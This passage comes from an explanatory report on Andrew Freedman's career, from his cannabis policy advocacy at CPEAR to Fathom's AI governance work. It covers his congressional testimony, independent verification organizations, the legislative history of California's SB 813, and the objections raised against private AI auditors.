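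This answers the charge that CPEAR simply promoted what its corporate members wanted, but not the charge about their influence. Large alcohol and tobacco companies had the money and distribution to do well in a national market, and they were paying for a group that hoped to write that market's rules. A good paper on small business cannot show which proposals CPEAR would fight for when its members' interests were at stake.

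The objection continued after Freedman's work at CPEAR ended. In 2025 Damian Fagon of the Parabola Center, which opposes corporate control of the cannabis market, criticized a poll that CPEAR had released after Freedman co-founded Fathom. Fagon compared CPEAR to a supposedly grassroots campaign against tobacco regulation that R.J. Reynolds had secretly funded in 1994. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because CPEAR announced its corporate members when it launched.

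### Testimony to Congress

On November 15, 2022, Freedman testified for CPEAR before a House Oversight subcommittee. His argument was that states had built working markets but could not fix some problems themselves. In his written statement, *Testimony of Andrew Freedman* (2022), he asked Congress for:

- a national minimum purchase age of 21
- minimum standards for testing, ingredients, labels, packaging and serving sizes
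- limits on unproven health claims, along with required health warnings
- money and rules for training police to recognize drugged drivers, and faster adoption of new ways to detect impairment
- federal support for the systems that states use to track marijuana from seed to sale

He also wanted more research and help for small and minority-owned businesses. CPEAR supported the States Reform Act, a bill from Republican Nancy Mace that would end the federal ban on marijuana and regulate it much like alcohol. It also supported the HOPE Act, which would help states clear marijuana convictions from people's records.

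Under questioning, Freedman was more direct about the federal ban. He recalled duffel bags of cash that Colorado businesses could not deposit, and said community banks had since taken on much of this business, at a cost. According to the transcript, House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Developments in State Cannabis Laws and Bipartisan Cannabis Reforms* (2022), he said that banking, insurance and pesticide problems could not really be addressed without "descheduling and regulation". Descheduling means removing marijuana from the Controlled Substances Act altogether. (The transcript also prints a stronger call for descheduling under his name, but it answers a question put to Paul Armentano of the legalization group NORML, and was almost certainly Armentano's.)

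Freedman said that states should lead on marijuana policy and the federal government should help. States would still decide where, when and how to sell marijuana, while national rules would assure buyers that a product was the same from one state to the next. He cited as a warning the case of hemp, which Congress legalized in 2018. The Food and Drug Administration had not created a clear route to market for most products containing CBD, a compound that hemp growers sell, or rules for the intoxicating products that companies were making from the plant. Freedman expected bad actors to leave the marijuana trade for hemp, where the rules were looser.

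The Parabola Center complained that day that CPEAR had not revealed whom it represented. The complaint was largely fair, although anyone could look up CPEAR's members. Freedman told the subcommittee that they included "regulated industries" but did not name Altria or any other alcohol or tobacco company in his spoken or written statement.

CPEAR's support for the States Reform Act is weaker evidence of corporate influence. Alcohol companies might well welcome regulating marijuana like alcohol, and some advocates opposed it. But Armentano recommended it at the hearing, and Mace entered a letter from NORML supporting her bill.

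Freedman also described his own experience inconsistently. He wrote that he had advised nearly 20 state governments, but at the hearing he said "nearly 20 governments" and later claimed to have worked for dozens of states. Westword's *Colorado’s First Marijuana Policy Czar Tells Feds to Hurry Up* put the number at about 20 state and local governments, which fits better with a client list that included Los Angeles County.

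Freedman testified that CPEAR took no position on whether a state should legalize marijuana, much as he had promised in 2017 that his firm would not campaign for legalization in other states. But he was no longer neutral about federal law, which he favored changing. He could defend this as an extension of his old job, because he had seen the federal ban interfere with banking and pesticide rules in Colorado. That is a good argument for changing the law, but people who wanted to keep the ban had reason to see him as an opponent.

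His independence from business had changed more. Altria and Constellation were not licensed marijuana businesses in any American state, so working for them may not have technically broken the firm's 2017 rule. But Koski had told Governing that the rule was meant to keep the firm as distant from the industry as a regulator would be, and CPEAR's funders included some of the industry's largest investors.

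## How did Freedman move into AI governance, and what has come of it?

Freedman co-founded Fathom in 2024 with Bri Treece, now its president, and Blake Pierson, who was still chief executive in October 2025. According to Fathom, philanthropists pay for its work and it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. This policy doesn't rule out donations from individuals who made their fortunes at technology companies. CPEAR, by contrast, relied on its corporate members for funding.

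No interview or biography appears to explain why Freedman left cannabis for AI. But he has explained how Fathom chose its cause, most fully in *Private Governance*, a July 2025 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Fathom began with the idea that AI would "break a lot of things", including government, and that technology companies should not decide alone how to repair them. It ran polls and met leaders from many industries. Freedman said everybody wanted some governance of AI, but almost nobody thought either heavy rules from above or leaving it to the AI companies would work. Fathom also held the Ashby Workshops, which brought together more than 180 AI experts.

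The search for a third option led to Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor at Johns Hopkins University. In 2019, she and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI safety, an idea she had been developing for other technologies for years. Freedman credited her with most of it, and she later became a senior adviser to Fathom. The polling is weak support for this design, because people who distrust both governments and AI companies do not necessarily want private regulators.

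Freedman was chief strategy officer at the time of the podcast. Pierson was chief executive on October 21, 2025, when Fathom (2025) announced that it had more than doubled its staff. By May 2026 Freedman was chief executive, according to an article he wrote with Hadfield, and by June Pierson was no longer on the team page. The reason for the change is unclear.

### Independent verification organizations

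The proposal divides regulation between government and private bodies, which Fathom first called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) and now calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). Government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and private bodies compete for its approval by showing that they have sound ways to test for it. AI developers choose among the approved bodies, which design and run the tests. Government can withdraw approval from a body that misleads it, loses its independence or falls behind the technology. Hadfield compared this with pollution control. A government can order factories to install a particular scrubber, or it can limit their emissions and let each factory find its own method. Her version adds independent firms that specialize in finding the best method and checking that factories use it. She originally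 wanted to make the system compulsory, but too few such firms exist for AI, so she and Freedman proposed starting with a voluntary system that gives participants some legal protection.

### What carries over from cannabis?

Freedman told the podcast that Colorado's system was strongest when officials could notice a problem and change the rules, as they did with edibles. He argued that nobody can write guardrails for AI that will still make sense in six months, so independent experts should keep revising them. He also thinks companies hand detailed government rules to a compliance department, which checks the boxes while the rest of the company carries on as before.

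The edibles story supports revising rules, but it is a poor argument for private regulators. A state agency wrote the Colorado rules and licensed every manufacturer, so companies had to comply or leave the market. The changes also took more than three years, which was tolerable for edibles, but AI developers now release new models every few months. And Colorado learned of its mistake from a small number of deaths and hospital visits, whereas the first serious accident with an AI-designed pathogen could kill millions. Freedman accepted much of this. He called marijuana "a much simpler policy than AI is ever gonna be", and said he wanted SB 813 to exclude harms too large for the system to handle.

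In his 2025 article, he also urged states to act on AI before Congress, calling federal legislation unrealistic in the political climate of the time. The article doesn't mention marijuana, but Colorado's legalization is the obvious precedent. But marijuana was easier for a state to regulate, because federal law kept the legal trade inside state lines and Colorado could track a plant from seed to sale. An AI model can serve customers in every state at once. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that developers would face conflicting standards, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own versions of the idea.

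Freedman's answer relies on tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Each state has its own tort law, but they have much in common, so evidence that a company took proper care in one state should also count in another. Several states could also oversee the same private body, and if one withdrew its approval, the others would know to investigate. This could work if states recognize the same bodies, but it does little for a company that has to pass different tests in different states. California has more leverage than Colorado had, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

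In *Campaigns in Emerging Issues*, a September 2024 talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Freedman used the example of cannabis to show how unlikely allies could work together on AI. Fathom has tried to bring such allies together. Its 2025 hires included a former adviser to Kamala Harris and a strategist who had worked for the Republican National Committee. In October 2026 it announced a bipartisan council of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts (Fathom, 2026).

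Coalitions with industry are harder to build in AI than in marijuana. Marijuana sellers could not open without a state license, which gave them a strong reason to talk with police chiefs. An AI company can usually sell its product whether or not talks succeed. In April 2025 the only listed supporters of SB 813 were Fathom and 21 individuals, while consumer lawyers and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. By July 2026 Fathom had gained allies among child-safety, privacy and AI safety groups, but TechNet was still opposed.

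### How SB 813 changed

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced SB 813 in February 2025. The legal protection it offered shrank over successive versions as the bill moved through the legislature (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Defeats a claim for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
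| May 2025 | Attorney General | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which other evidence can overcome |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Presumption removed |
| July 2026 | A new state commission | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
| September 2026, enacted | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

The March 2025 version of the bill gave companies more protection than Freedman had described. His article said a company would lose its protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, but the bill made an exception only for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed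 a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection, and the committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee held it back in May. In July, Freedman told the podcast that the bill needed "quite a bit of revision" and that a commission with technical expertise should probably share the Attorney General's role. The January 2026 rewrite gave that role to a commission, and the Senate passed the bill 31–7.

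In August legislators dropped the commission too and gave its work to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the final version 67–6 on August 30. The Senate agreed to it the same day, by 39–0 according to the roll call in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) or 37–0 according to the bill's history. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to:

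- set out what an organization must submit when it applies to become an IVO, including its proposed tests and methods
- develop criteria for approving IVOs, covering their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess
- develop procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its approval
- publish its requirements and criteria, and keep them under review

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Developers are not required to hire an IVO.

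This is much less than Freedman and Hadfield proposed. The law creates a way to approve and remove private bodies, but it does not require the agency to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, which was government's main job in the original idea. Freedman had also told the podcast that certifiers would have to keep proving their worth to the state, for example by showing that the cars they certified crashed less often. Under the law, an IVO's annual report must cover its methods, any changes to its application, and any changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence, but it need not include results.

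The final version of SB 813 also drops most of the protection in court that developers would have gained from an audit. Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that no special defense was necessary because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, and the bill's wording now comes close to that position. Developers may still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers.

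### Objections

The 2025 Senate analysis called Fathom "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom had told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organizations that could qualify. The bill it was sponsoring could therefore have given it official power over AI companies, with few competitors. Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill doubted that anyone in the country except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements.

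The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked Freedman whether Fathom saw itself as one of these private regulators. Freedman said that Fathom wanted to show the idea could work and was giving small grants to technical partners. He added that it would remain a nonprofit, with no plan for anyone to profit from owning a stake in it. This addresses concerns about private gain, but a nonprofit can still want influence, and Freedman did not rule out applying to become a regulator. By June 2026 Fathom had a vice president of "AI assurance provider services", which suggests that it means to support auditors rather than become one. The enacted law allows nonprofits to apply, so Fathom could easily settle the question by promising not to apply.

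Business groups had different complaints from the consumer lawyers. In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce argued that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise, that terms such as "heightened care" were vague, and that the bill shut industry out. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Chamber then objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transportation and every other field. The final law partly met these objections by dropping the commission, adding company engineers to the working groups and requiring the agency to follow existing auditing standards where practicable.

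Some of the same groups had inadvertently made a good case for the bill in a letter opposing AB 1405, a companion measure. The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for audits and for auditors' conduct. That is a fair reason not to require audits immediately, but it is also a reason for the state to start deciding who is qualified to do them, which is most of what SB 813 now does.

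Labenz also raised a concern from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that only large companies could afford certification, leaving start-ups at a disadvantage. Freedman replied that private bodies could offer a lighter process to a ten-person company with a limited product, and could adjust it faster than a legislature could amend a law. He thought start-ups might even gain, because large firms already had ways to show customers that their products were safe. This is reasonable, but it depends on some IVO being willing to take small clients.

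The most serious objection is that developers will pick the most lenient IVO. The Senate analysis warned of a "race to the bottom" in which private bodies lower their standards to win clients. Labenz compared these bodies to the credit rating agencies, which he said the industry had "totally captured" before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield answered that government had required companies to use the rating agencies, shielded the agencies from liability and hardly checked their work. Under her plan, government's main task would be to check the private bodies.

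Freedman said that AI companies should not provide a certifier's start-up money, and that government should examine the certifier's finances to make sure it could refuse a certificate and still stay in business. If a certifier had to approve four out of five AI companies to survive, he said, it would find a way to approve them. He also admitted that the plan would fail if officials lost interest in holding certifiers to account, though he said this is true of any regulator.

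The enacted law meets only part of this standard. A company may pay the IVO that assesses it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The state must also consider whether an IVO can keep its financial relationships from affecting its judgment. But a company that dislikes a finding can still hire a different IVO next time, or none, because the system is voluntary. Freedman's test of whether an auditor could afford to lose a client would help, and the agency could still add it to the criteria.

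Labenz suggested requiring AI companies to buy insurance instead, which would give insurers a reason to demand good safety practices. Freedman said insurers did not yet know how to price the risks and would need independent experts to tell them. He added that insurers had little reason to worry about a catastrophe so large that nobody would be left to file a claim. He is probably right that insurance cannot replace testing, although insurers could become important customers for it.

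### After the signing

Illinois had by then gone further than California. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring annual independent audits of major developers of the most advanced AI (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, and their support weakens the case for keeping California's system voluntary, at least for the largest companies.

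California followed on September 18, when Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Fathom said the order would speed up SB 813. The resulting roadmap, released on November 18, recommends compulsory independent oversight, enforceable safety standards and emergency powers to shut down dangerous models. Fathom said the roadmap reflected many of its own recommendations. Freedman called it "a detailed roadmap" and said "the time for navel-gazing is over", according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

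Congress has also taken up the idea, though Freedman had thought it unrealistic at the federal level. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to use an IVO licensed by a federal center. In July Fathom welcomed another bill, the FRONTIER Act, as the most complete federal plan yet for independent verification. The June draft uses the term "IVO", which suggests that Fathom's work had some influence, though Hadfield's proposal is older than Fathom and many others were calling for outside audits by then.

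The California roadmap's main recommendations still need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on it after taking office in January 2027.
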